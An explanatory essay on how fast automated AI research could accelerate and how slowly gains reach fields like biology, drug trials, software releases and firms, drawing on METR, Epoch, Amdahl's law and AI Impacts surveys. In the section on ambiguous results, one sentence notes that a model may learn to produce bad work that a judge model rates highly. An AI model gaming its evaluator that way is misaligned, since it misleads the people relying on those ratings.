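1. For software efficiency to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the work gets done twice as fast.
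3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and if it is below 1, they slow down. The table shows how long ten doublings would take, which is roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency, if the first took six months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
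|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 27 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |

Even when r is 1.2, progress speeds up gradually, although the tenth doubling takes only about two months. Small differences in r matter a great deal, and nobody knows its value well. Erdil and Barnett accept that runaway progress would be about as likely as not if research depended only on effort, which means r could easily be above or below 1. r may also fall as researchers use up the best ideas.

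### The need for experiments

The main objection to this calculation is that researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the number of chips hasn't changed. Suppose that researchers and experiments matter equally, according to what economists call a Cobb-Douglas formula:

research output = √(researchers × experiments)

If the number of AI researchers doubles but the number of experiments doesn't, output rises by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. With r at 1.2, that is 1.26 times as long, so progress slows down. Progress would speed up only if r were above 2.

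The usual reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Researchers and experiments then both double, and the original formula applies again. AI researchers might also waste fewer experiments by catching bugs before a run starts or learning more from small runs.

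This reply works well for experiments on small models. But some ideas work in small models and fail in the largest ones, so they have to be tested at large scale, and a test that needs a tenth of a company's chips still needs a tenth after the algorithms improve. With r at 1.2, the need for such tests could determine whether automated research speeds up or slows down.

### What METR found at Anthropic

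METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the speed of AI research, and estimates that AI development at Anthropic has become about twice as fast. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent more than eleven weeks on it. They interviewed staff about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

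METR estimates Anthropic's pace in October 2026 at twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The range it gives, 1.3 to 3 times, is the team's judgment of which values wouldn't surprise them, not a confidence interval. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

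The result depends heavily on how METR does the calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. For example, if Anthropic really gained ten points a year before October 2025 but the index recorded only seven, a current gain of 14 points a year would look like a doubling when the pace had risen by only 40%. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the 1.4 would be weaker evidence about Anthropic.

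METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times what it was before. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This finding could be consistent with METR's about training compute, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano's analysis doesn't show how much AI contributed. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies.

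A new technique can also speed up progress without any help from automated researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data that had been held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Another technique as useful as that one could speed up progress again, even if AI contributes little to its discovery.

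Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redaction of the key evidence, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He said publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is some reassurance that METR wasn't simply confirming its expectations. The conclusion is probably the best estimate available, but the public has to take much of it on trust.

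According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. People can therefore disagree about whether this acceleration has happened even at a single company with a numerical threshold.

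### How much faster researchers work

Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms alone have to make up the difference. For example, if each used to contribute half of all progress, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of two to three.
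- Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers' work. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, if AI doesn't increase the compute for experiments, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast to find better algorithms two to three times as fast.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary speedup may have grown to about ten times, though she considers this figure very uncertain.

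A tenfold speedup here means that Anthropic gets as much done as it would if its researchers had no AI but could think, type, read and hold meetings ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". The post examines Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain and considers it very unlikely that AI had sped up researchers that much in this sense.

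Anthropic's staff have since given even higher numbers. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. This is close to Cotra's figure, but Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and one person's speedup isn't the same as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's own research has also shown that accurate answers to this kind of question are hard to get.

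If AI can't speed up one tenth of a researcher's work, the researcher can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Cotra's figure of a tenfold speedup therefore implies that AI helps with nearly everything researchers do, including their thinking and discussions. That is possible but hard to reconcile with how badly AI models do on METR's judgment tasks.

Her figure also depends on the Cobb-Douglas formula, which implies that experiments limit research less than Erdil and Barnett would expect. With their elasticity of substitution of 0.7, researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of algorithmic progress, and about 26 times as fast to triple it. A 26-fold speedup is very hard to believe. So if AI is making algorithms improve three times as fast, experiments probably limit AI research less than Erdil and Barnett's figure suggests.

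None of this directly measures r, because people still direct Anthropic's research and its hardware hasn't stayed fixed. Cotra's point about easy ideas suggests that progress will slow unless AI keeps getting more helpful. She thinks AI may improve fast enough to keep progress accelerating, and says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, because it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

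### What AI can do without people

The formula for r assumes that AI does all the research, but AI still needs a lot of help from people. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam argues that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He agrees that AI already makes researchers more productive and that large models help train smaller ones. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without people, but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

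Naam relies mostly on company data. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none fully autonomously. To replace researchers, AI would have to complete many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months.

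If one failure ruined a whole project, an AI with an 86% success rate on each step would complete only about 16% of projects with 12 steps and 5% of projects with 20. However, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks in October, which is much better than this calculation predicts. Newer models explain some of the difference, but the agents can probably also notice and fix many of their own mistakes.

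These figures are compatible with METR's estimate. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and an assistant that often fails when left alone can still save a lot of time if a person notices the failures and steps in. Naam's evidence is therefore a weak argument against the speedup at Anthropic, but a stronger one against expecting full automation very soon. As long as people have to choose the research directions and fix failed tasks, each additional copy of the AI will help less, because people won't have time to supervise every copy.

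### How much of the speedup reaches other fields

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration METR found may not extend to "messy" tasks, where success is harder to define. If it doesn't, AI research could become much faster without speeding up many other fields.

The example from the discussion of time horizons shows what is at stake. If AI's horizon in some field is 50 times shorter than its present horizon in software, and doubles every 20 months, it will take more than nine years to reach software's present level. Suppose that automated research speeds up AI progress, but that only a share of the extra speed reaches this field:

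new pace = old pace × (1 + share × (speedup − 1))

The table gives the time the field would then need:

| Share of the extra speed that reaches the field | AI progress is twice as fast | AI progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 9.4 years |
| A quarter | 7.5 years | 2.9 years |
| All | 4.7 years | 0.9 years |

If progress becomes twice as fast, the field still needs several years even with the full benefit. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a quarter of the benefit brings the date forward by more than six years. A forecaster who expects very fast AI research can therefore expect a much earlier date without believing that every field will benefit equally.

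Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mostly about how large the speedup from software-only feedback will be, but they also seem to disagree about how much of it would reach other fields. Kokotajlo expects automated research to remove many of AI's remaining weaknesses, including its need for so much data. Erdil's comparison with chess engines suggests that better algorithms can help with some tasks and not others.

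METR's findings support Kokotajlo's case for a large speedup, because they suggest that research can accelerate without faster growth in training compute. They offer little evidence about how far the benefits would spread because, as Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning (training on many automatically checked attempts) is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

Faster growth in AI companies' revenue doesn't show that AI has started to improve faster in other fields, even though revenue includes what customers pay for help with messy work. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's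 tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does.

### Fields with little data

Algorithms that learn from fewer examples would probably help fields with little data more than any other algorithmic improvement. But r doesn't measure how many examples an algorithm needs. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for training but requires just as many examples doubles software efficiency, yet it doesn't help a field that is short of examples. Automated researchers could therefore make AI far cheaper without making it any better at learning rare skills.

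Suppose AI needs a million examples to learn a task and the field has only 10,000. AI's data efficiency then has to improve a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings. If it doubles once a year, closing the gap takes almost seven years. If automated research makes this progress ten times as fast, closing the gap takes about eight months.

Such progress seems possible, because people learn many skills from far fewer examples than AI needs. AI researchers can also study the problem without waiting for more data from the fields that lack it. For example, they can train a model on 1% of the available programming examples and have a computer check how well it programs. Research on data efficiency can therefore get quick, automatic feedback, and AI is best at problems with that kind of feedback.

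This is probably the best argument for Kokotajlo's view, but it has limits. A method that works for programming might not work for physical skills, where the data are very different. No algorithm can learn from information that nobody has recorded. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks slightly worse than an hour ago, but if the hospital's records contain only pulse and temperature, a model trained on them can't learn what the nurse saw. It would need camera footage or its own experience on the ward.

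### Slow and ambiguous results

Some fields have plenty of data but take a long time to show whether a decision was right. A company may need a year to find out whether a reorganisation worked. If AI has to learn from its own decisions, the minimum learning time is roughly:

learning time = number of rounds × length of a round

If current methods needed ten rounds of decisions, each followed by a year of waiting, an AI that learned five times as much from each round would need two years instead of ten. Thousands of copies could also make decisions in different companies at once and pool what they learned. But neither a better algorithm nor more copies could shorten the year of waiting in each round.

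AI can avoid some of the waiting if early signs reliably predict the final result, or if old records show how similar decisions turned out. Companies have made millions of hiring decisions, for example, and later found out how many of those employees did well. But these records mostly describe choices that people considered sensible. They contain little information about the people a company turned down, and even less about untried ways of organising a company.

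Ambiguous results cause a different problem, because someone has to judge the work. METR's researchers had to evaluate the tests that AI models designed for them. If each evaluation took an hour, one expert working full-time would need about 50 years to evaluate 100,000 attempts. A more efficient algorithm might learn from a hundred evaluations, which would take two or three weeks.

AI companies can also train a second model to imitate the experts and judge the work the experts haven't reviewed. But the first model may then learn to produce bad work that the second model rates highly. And when experts disagree about what good work is, as they often do in philosophy, researchers still have to choose whose judgments the AI should learn from.

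AI research has many of these problems too. Researchers may need months to find out whether an approach was worth pursuing, and they often disagree about which approaches are promising. An AI that fully replaced them would need good judgment about such questions. If developers found a general way to teach it that judgment, the same method might work in management, law or philosophy. Progress is therefore more likely to spread to other fields after full automation than after the kind of speedup METR found at Anthropic, where people still supply much of the judgment.

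However, AI companies might automate their research with a method that doesn't work in other fields. They can test many ideas on small models in a day and use the results to train an AI to recognise promising ideas. Managers couldn't do the same, because they can't test a reorganisation on a small copy of their company and get the results the next day.

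## What slows other fields after capable AI exists

Suppose AI can do all the thinking in a field as well as the best people there. In biology, it could choose the next experiment, but the cells would still take days to grow. A person or a robot would have to handle the samples, a regulator would have to approve any new drug, and hospitals would have to start using it. The lag between capable AI and progress in a field depends on how much of the field's time goes into steps like these, and on whether AI can speed them up too.

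### The bottleneck formula

Let p be the share of a project's time that goes into work AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster AI makes that work. If the project used to take one year, the part that AI can't help with still takes 1 − p years, and the rest takes p/s. The whole project therefore speeds up by:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows the overall speedup for several values of p and s:

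| Share of time that AI can speed up (p) | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI can speed up only the tasks that take 80% of a project's time, even an infinitely fast AI makes the project only five times as fast. If AI can speed up tasks that take 99% of the time, and does them 100 times as fast, the project becomes about 50 times as fast. Once AI is very fast, the length of the lag depends much more on the share of the project it can speed up than on any further gain in its speed.

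The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, and p measures time, not effort. If a technician spends ten minutes preparing a cell culture that then grows for three days, an AI that did all of the technician's work would save only ten minutes.

p differs a lot between fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that formal and theoretical subjects may speed up first, because other sciences still have bottlenecks in testing their hypotheses. In medicine, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, reviewed published speedups for nine research tasks, of which only running the experiments is physical. They conclude that current AI could make research about twice as fast, and that future AI could make thinking tasks up to 100 times as fast and physical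 tasks up to 25 times.

Those two figures leave out waiting. Suppose a project spends 60% of its time on thinking and writing, 30% on laboratory work and 10% on biological processes that nobody can speed up. With the maximum speedups, the project becomes about 8.5 times as fast, and waiting takes up 85% of its new, shorter duration.

Hebenstreit and his co-authors also asked eight senior biomedical researchers for their views. The researchers doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments, but thought it could plausibly do so for writing and reviewing papers. All eight saw scientists' slow uptake of new tools as a critical bottleneck. The sample is very small, and the study covers only faster versions of current methods, deliberately leaving out the possibility that AI could replace some experiments altogether.

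### Drug development

Drug development has well-documented delays. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a report for the US Department of Health and Human Services, estimate how long each stage takes. Companies often begin one phase of human trials before the last one has finished, so the table gives the average time from the start of each stage to the start of the next. The last row of the process ends with a decision by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

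| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Non-clinical work, including animal tests | 31.2 |
| Phase 1: safety and dosage, usually in 20 to 100 people | 16.6 |
| Phase 2: early evidence of benefit, in several hundred patients | 27.2 |
| Phase 3: full test of safety and benefit, in 300 to 3,000 patients or more | 25.9 |
| FDA review | 16.2 |
| **Total** | **117.1** |

If AI made all the non-clinical work 100 times as fast and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 9.8 years to 7.2. In the formula, p is 27% and the overall speedup is less than 1.4. Even this overstates the gain, because it assumes the non-clinical stage would take less than ten days, and the FDA can take 30 days just to decide whether human trials may begin.

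Other estimates of the time from first human trial to approval are somewhat longer than the table's 7.2 years. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 8.3 years for 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, with little change over the decade. For approvals from 2020 to 2024, IQVIA, which provides data and trial services to drug makers, gives medians ranging from about 7.6 years for infectious diseases to 9.2 for immunology.

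These times can be shortened, though. Brown and colleagues found that drugs in the FDA's accelerated approval programme spent about three years less in development, although some of the difference may come from the drugs themselves. The fastest, a lung cancer drug, took 984 days. A cystic fibrosis drug took 1,043 days without accelerated approval. It was the company's fourth drug for that disease, and each of the first three had taken more than 2,000 days. Knowing a disease well can evidently save years, and AI might give other companies some of that knowledge sooner.

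AI could also increase the number of new drugs without making any single drug arrive faster. According to Sertkaya and Berger, only 8.5% of the candidates that enter non-clinical development reach the market, and Phase 2 has the lowest success rate of any stage, with 35.9% of candidates moving on to Phase 3. If AI picked candidates well enough to double that rate, 17% would reach the market, but the first of these drugs would still arrive after the usual seven years or so of trials and review.

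Testing more drugs also requires more volunteers. A drug that goes through all three trial phases needs about 2,100 participants, based on Sertkaya and Berger's averages. AI may help find suitable patients by searching health records, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out, but it can't increase the number of people who have a rare disease.

### Laboratory robots

Robots can already do some laboratory work much faster than people. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples at a time and ran 688 experiments in eight days. At half a day per experiment, a person would have needed almost a year. Another robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, only 1.7 times as fast.

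Shipping, planning and gaps in operation can slow research even when AI chooses the experiments and a robot runs them. One protein engineering project done this way took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual six to 12. The scientists thought better planning could reduce that to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

*The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes a potential 100-fold acceleration of discovery once AI runs such laboratories. Much of the gain would come from equipment no longer sitting idle while researchers analyse data and plan the next experiment. Such a speedup is plausible in the search for promising molecules, where a laboratory can repeat a short cycle many times. It doesn't apply to Phase 3 trials, where researchers have to wait to see how patients respond to treatment.

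A field also needs enough robots. If it has 1% of the robots it needs and that number doubles every year, it won't have enough for more than six and a half years, however good the software is. Biology laboratories need fewer machines than construction or nursing, so their delay could be much shorter.

### Tacit knowledge

Some skills are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI that does well on written biology tests can help beginners in a real laboratory.

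A study randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had eight weeks, without a teacher, to work on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with it succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62.

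So few people finished the core tasks that the trial couldn't reliably detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models don't give beginners a very large benefit, but only weak evidence against a smaller but still useful one.

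It is also unclear how much of the difficulty came from tacit knowledge. Growing cells depends a lot on hands-on skill, yet even the group without AI did better at it than Hong and colleagues had expected. Participants did worse than expected at assembling DNA, partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. A better model might not make those mistakes. But both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do a task teaches some skills better than text does.

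A much stronger AI could watch the work through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen. It could also direct experienced technicians instead of beginners. The trial tested neither, so its results are weak evidence of how fast a well-staffed laboratory could work under such an AI.

Office work also involves tacit knowledge. In a June 2025 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site, Patel compared using AI to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way. He guessed that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because AI couldn't learn an employer's preferences over months as a person does.

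Greenblatt replied that AI differs from people here only in degree. He said it is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples to learn from, but is improving in both respects. If he is right, this obstacle will shrink as AI improves, but researchers will still have to wait for cells to grow, however capable AI becomes.

### From writing software to releasing it

Software needs no laboratory and usually no licence, so faster coding should lead quickly to more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

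Commits, or saved code changes, rose by 40% when developers used tools that complete a line of code, by 140% when they also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180% when they added agents that work alone. But the full set of tools raised the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues think people slowed the later stages, because someone still had to review the code and prepare the release.

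If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and releases became 1.3 times as frequent, then by the bottleneck formula, coding was roughly 36% of the work behind a release. Even infinitely fast coding would raise the release rate only about 56% above its original level, unless AI also took over some of the other work.

Better AI tools have increased releases, but not enough to close the gap with commits. Line completion alone raised releases by about 10%, and later agents raised them by three times as much. But the increase in releases fell from about a quarter of the increase in commits to a sixth. An AI that could review code as reliably as a senior engineer might remove the bottleneck, but the data can't show what would happen then.

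More software also doesn't mean people use more of it. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had generally grown, but the apps' total use in their first three months hadn't. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies build for themselves, where AI's effect could be larger.

### Liability and licensing

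In many fields, a mistake can injure someone or cost a lot of money. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation about how fast AI can spread, Narayanan argues that AI agents work better where errors do little harm. A research assistant that writes a flawed report does less damage than a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing. He expects AI to learn to handle unusual cases mostly by doing real tasks in real organisations, which takes time and requires people willing to put up with its mistakes.

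A regulator or insurer may want proof that serious errors are rare. If an AI handles n independent cases without a serious error, there is a simple rule for how high the true error rate could still be, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n

To show that an AI doctor makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 patients, a regulator would need to see it treat about 30,000 patients without one. A hospital that treats 100 patients a day would take 300 days to treat that many, but 100 such hospitals would take three days. Testing AI in many places at once can therefore build up a safety record quickly. But if the harm takes five years to appear, as it might with a missed cancer, the regulator has to wait five years however many hospitals take part.

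A good record may not be enough if the law requires a person to sign a prescription or allows only a lawyer to represent a client. Somebody also has to pay when the AI is wrong. AI can draft a new liability law in seconds, but a legislature still has to pass it. Cotra grants in the same conversation that the most cautious adopters, such as those in medicine and law, will determine when AI replaces the last job. She is more concerned with AI's first explosive effects, which could come much earlier and in places with few rules.

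### How firms reorganise

Companies can be slow to adopt a technology even when no rule prevents them. In the keynote on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan compares AI to electricity in factories. At first, owners only replaced their steam engines with electric generators, which didn't work well. The benefits came once they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line, and once training and labour laws changed too. That took 40 years. He expects AI to require similar changes, and thinks they have barely begun even in software.

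Current figures show steady but unspectacular growth in AI adoption. The share of American firms that say they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years. But the figure measures how many firms use AI, not how much work it does for them, so a company where AI drafts a few letters may count the same as one where it runs the accounts department.

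Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. This could mean that the agents don't yet do much of value, or that the firms haven't reorganised around them.

Neither survey measures how fast firms would adopt an AI that could do whole jobs without supervision. Firms now have to build a new process around an assistant that needs checking. They might adopt a reliable replacement much sooner, which would make the delay that Scott Alexander calls the diffusion gap shorter than current trends suggest. Factory electrification is also an imperfect comparison, because a capable AI could help plan the reorganisation, which an electric motor couldn't. New companies could also organise themselves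 around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. This would be harder in fields such as hospital care, where a new company needs buildings, licences and patients' trust.

### The case for fast progress in biology

The best-known argument for a short delay in biology is in Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who trained in biology and runs Anthropic, thinks AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He counts from the arrival of "powerful AI", which, by a definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

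His argument begins with how biology advances. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks more talent could produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast, for three reasons:

- The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches.
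- Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

Amodei doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into a single year, because experiments take time and scientists have to repeat some of them before they get things right.

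*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) arrives at a similar figure with the bottleneck formula. It assumes that 90% of scientific work, including experiments, is routine and 10% is insight that has to come one step at a time, so speeding up the routine work can make science at most ten times as fast. The similar figure gives Amodei's argument little support, because he makes nearly the opposite assumption, that AI will supply the insight and experiments will limit progress. If insight and experiments both limit progress, the speedup could be well below tenfold.

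Amodei replies that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics supports this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug with three times the effect needs only about a ninth as many patients. He cites COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months, as an example of how quickly approval can come when something works very well. He expects about a year per drug to be achievable.

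But a large benefit doesn't make side effects easier to find. By the 3/n rule, regulators need to see no cases of a side effect in about 3,000 patients to be confident that it affects fewer than one in 1,000. Some harms also take years to appear. A year is therefore more realistic for a drug that saves people who would otherwise die within months than for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

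Amodei's forecast depends heavily on how long trials take. Suppose AI makes discoveries at a steady rate for ten years. If each treatment then needs 7.2 years of trials and review, only 28% of the discoveries will have reached patients by the end of the decade. If each needs only one year, 90% will have. If the period is five years, a 7.2-year delay means none will have reached patients by the end. AI could still transform biological knowledge in that time, but to transform medicine too, it would have to make trials much shorter.

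Amodei argues that scarce data, slow experiments and regulation will hold AI back a lot at first, but that it will gradually find ways around them. It might develop cell models or simulations that predict what a drug will do in people, so that researchers need fewer trials. It might also help improve the trial system or create places with less bureaucracy. All of these would increase p in the formula, which makes large speedups possible.

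Working around a bottleneck also takes time. Before regulators rely on simulated patients, they will want to compare the predictions with what happens to real patients. Records of old trials can help with part of this, but they cover few drugs that work in completely new ways. The first such drugs may therefore have to go through ordinary trials, and simulation would speed up only later ones.

### What a short lag would require

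Cutting the average drug's development from 9.8 years to one year requires a speedup of almost ten times. If AI speeds up part of the work 100-fold and the rest takes as long as before, that part has to account for about 91% of the current time. Non-clinical work accounts for only 27%, so AI would also have to speed up about 75 of the 86 months of trials and review. That would require drugs with large benefits, early signs of success that regulators trust, and reviews that take weeks. This seems possible for some deadly diseases, but hard to imagine for most drugs unless regulators change what they require.

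Desk work has no equivalent of a Phase 3 trial, so the lag there could be a year or two if AI learns a new job quickly and makes few enough mistakes that firms can stop checking everything. Cotra and Narayanan largely agree on what evidence would suggest a lag that short. If AI trained mainly on games, code and simulations became reliable at messy real-world tasks, Narayanan would count it strongly against his view that real-world testing limits the speed of progress. He would also find it very convincing if a small team built a reliable agent for something like planning a wedding, even if the agent were too slow and expensive to sell.

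Physical work needs machines as well as skill, so its lag can be short only if factories build robots in large numbers before AI can make full use of them. Other fields can also begin their slow steps before AI research is fully automated. Suppose a hospital system needs seven years to test AI, change its rules and retrain its staff. If it waits until AI research is fully automated, the lag is at least seven years. Starting five years earlier with weaker AI could shorten the lag to as little as two years, provided the work carries over to the stronger systems.

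## How forecasts change when the question is split

A hospital that wants to prepare early needs one forecast of when AI will take over AI research and another of how long medicine will take to follow. Most published forecasts give a single date for all fields. Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, show how much such a date can depend on the wording of the question.

### Two questions about nearly the same event

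In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues, and asked about human-level AI in two ways (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One group of 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of 774 estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions included instructions to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

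The combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, or very nearly.

The same gap appears in other years. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results for its 1,580 respondents:

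| Year of survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the expected dates for all tasks and all occupations has almost halved, but both dates have also moved closer to the present. In all three surveys, the expected wait for all occupations was about four times as long as the wait for all tasks.

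Grace and her co-authors don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities:

- People who dated the automation of all occupations had first dated four specific ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job that they expected to be among the last. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
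- People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".
- They may have answered the question about occupations as if it asked when employers would adopt AI, despite the instruction.

Sarma and colleagues make the last mistake in their report on AGI forecasts. They describe the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, though the question explicitly ruled out deployment. A researcher filling in a questionnaire could easily misread it too. The difference in assumptions about science seems less important, because only a very severe disruption could delay AI by 69 years. AI Impacts could test whether asking about specific jobs affects the answers by also asking about them before the question on tasks.

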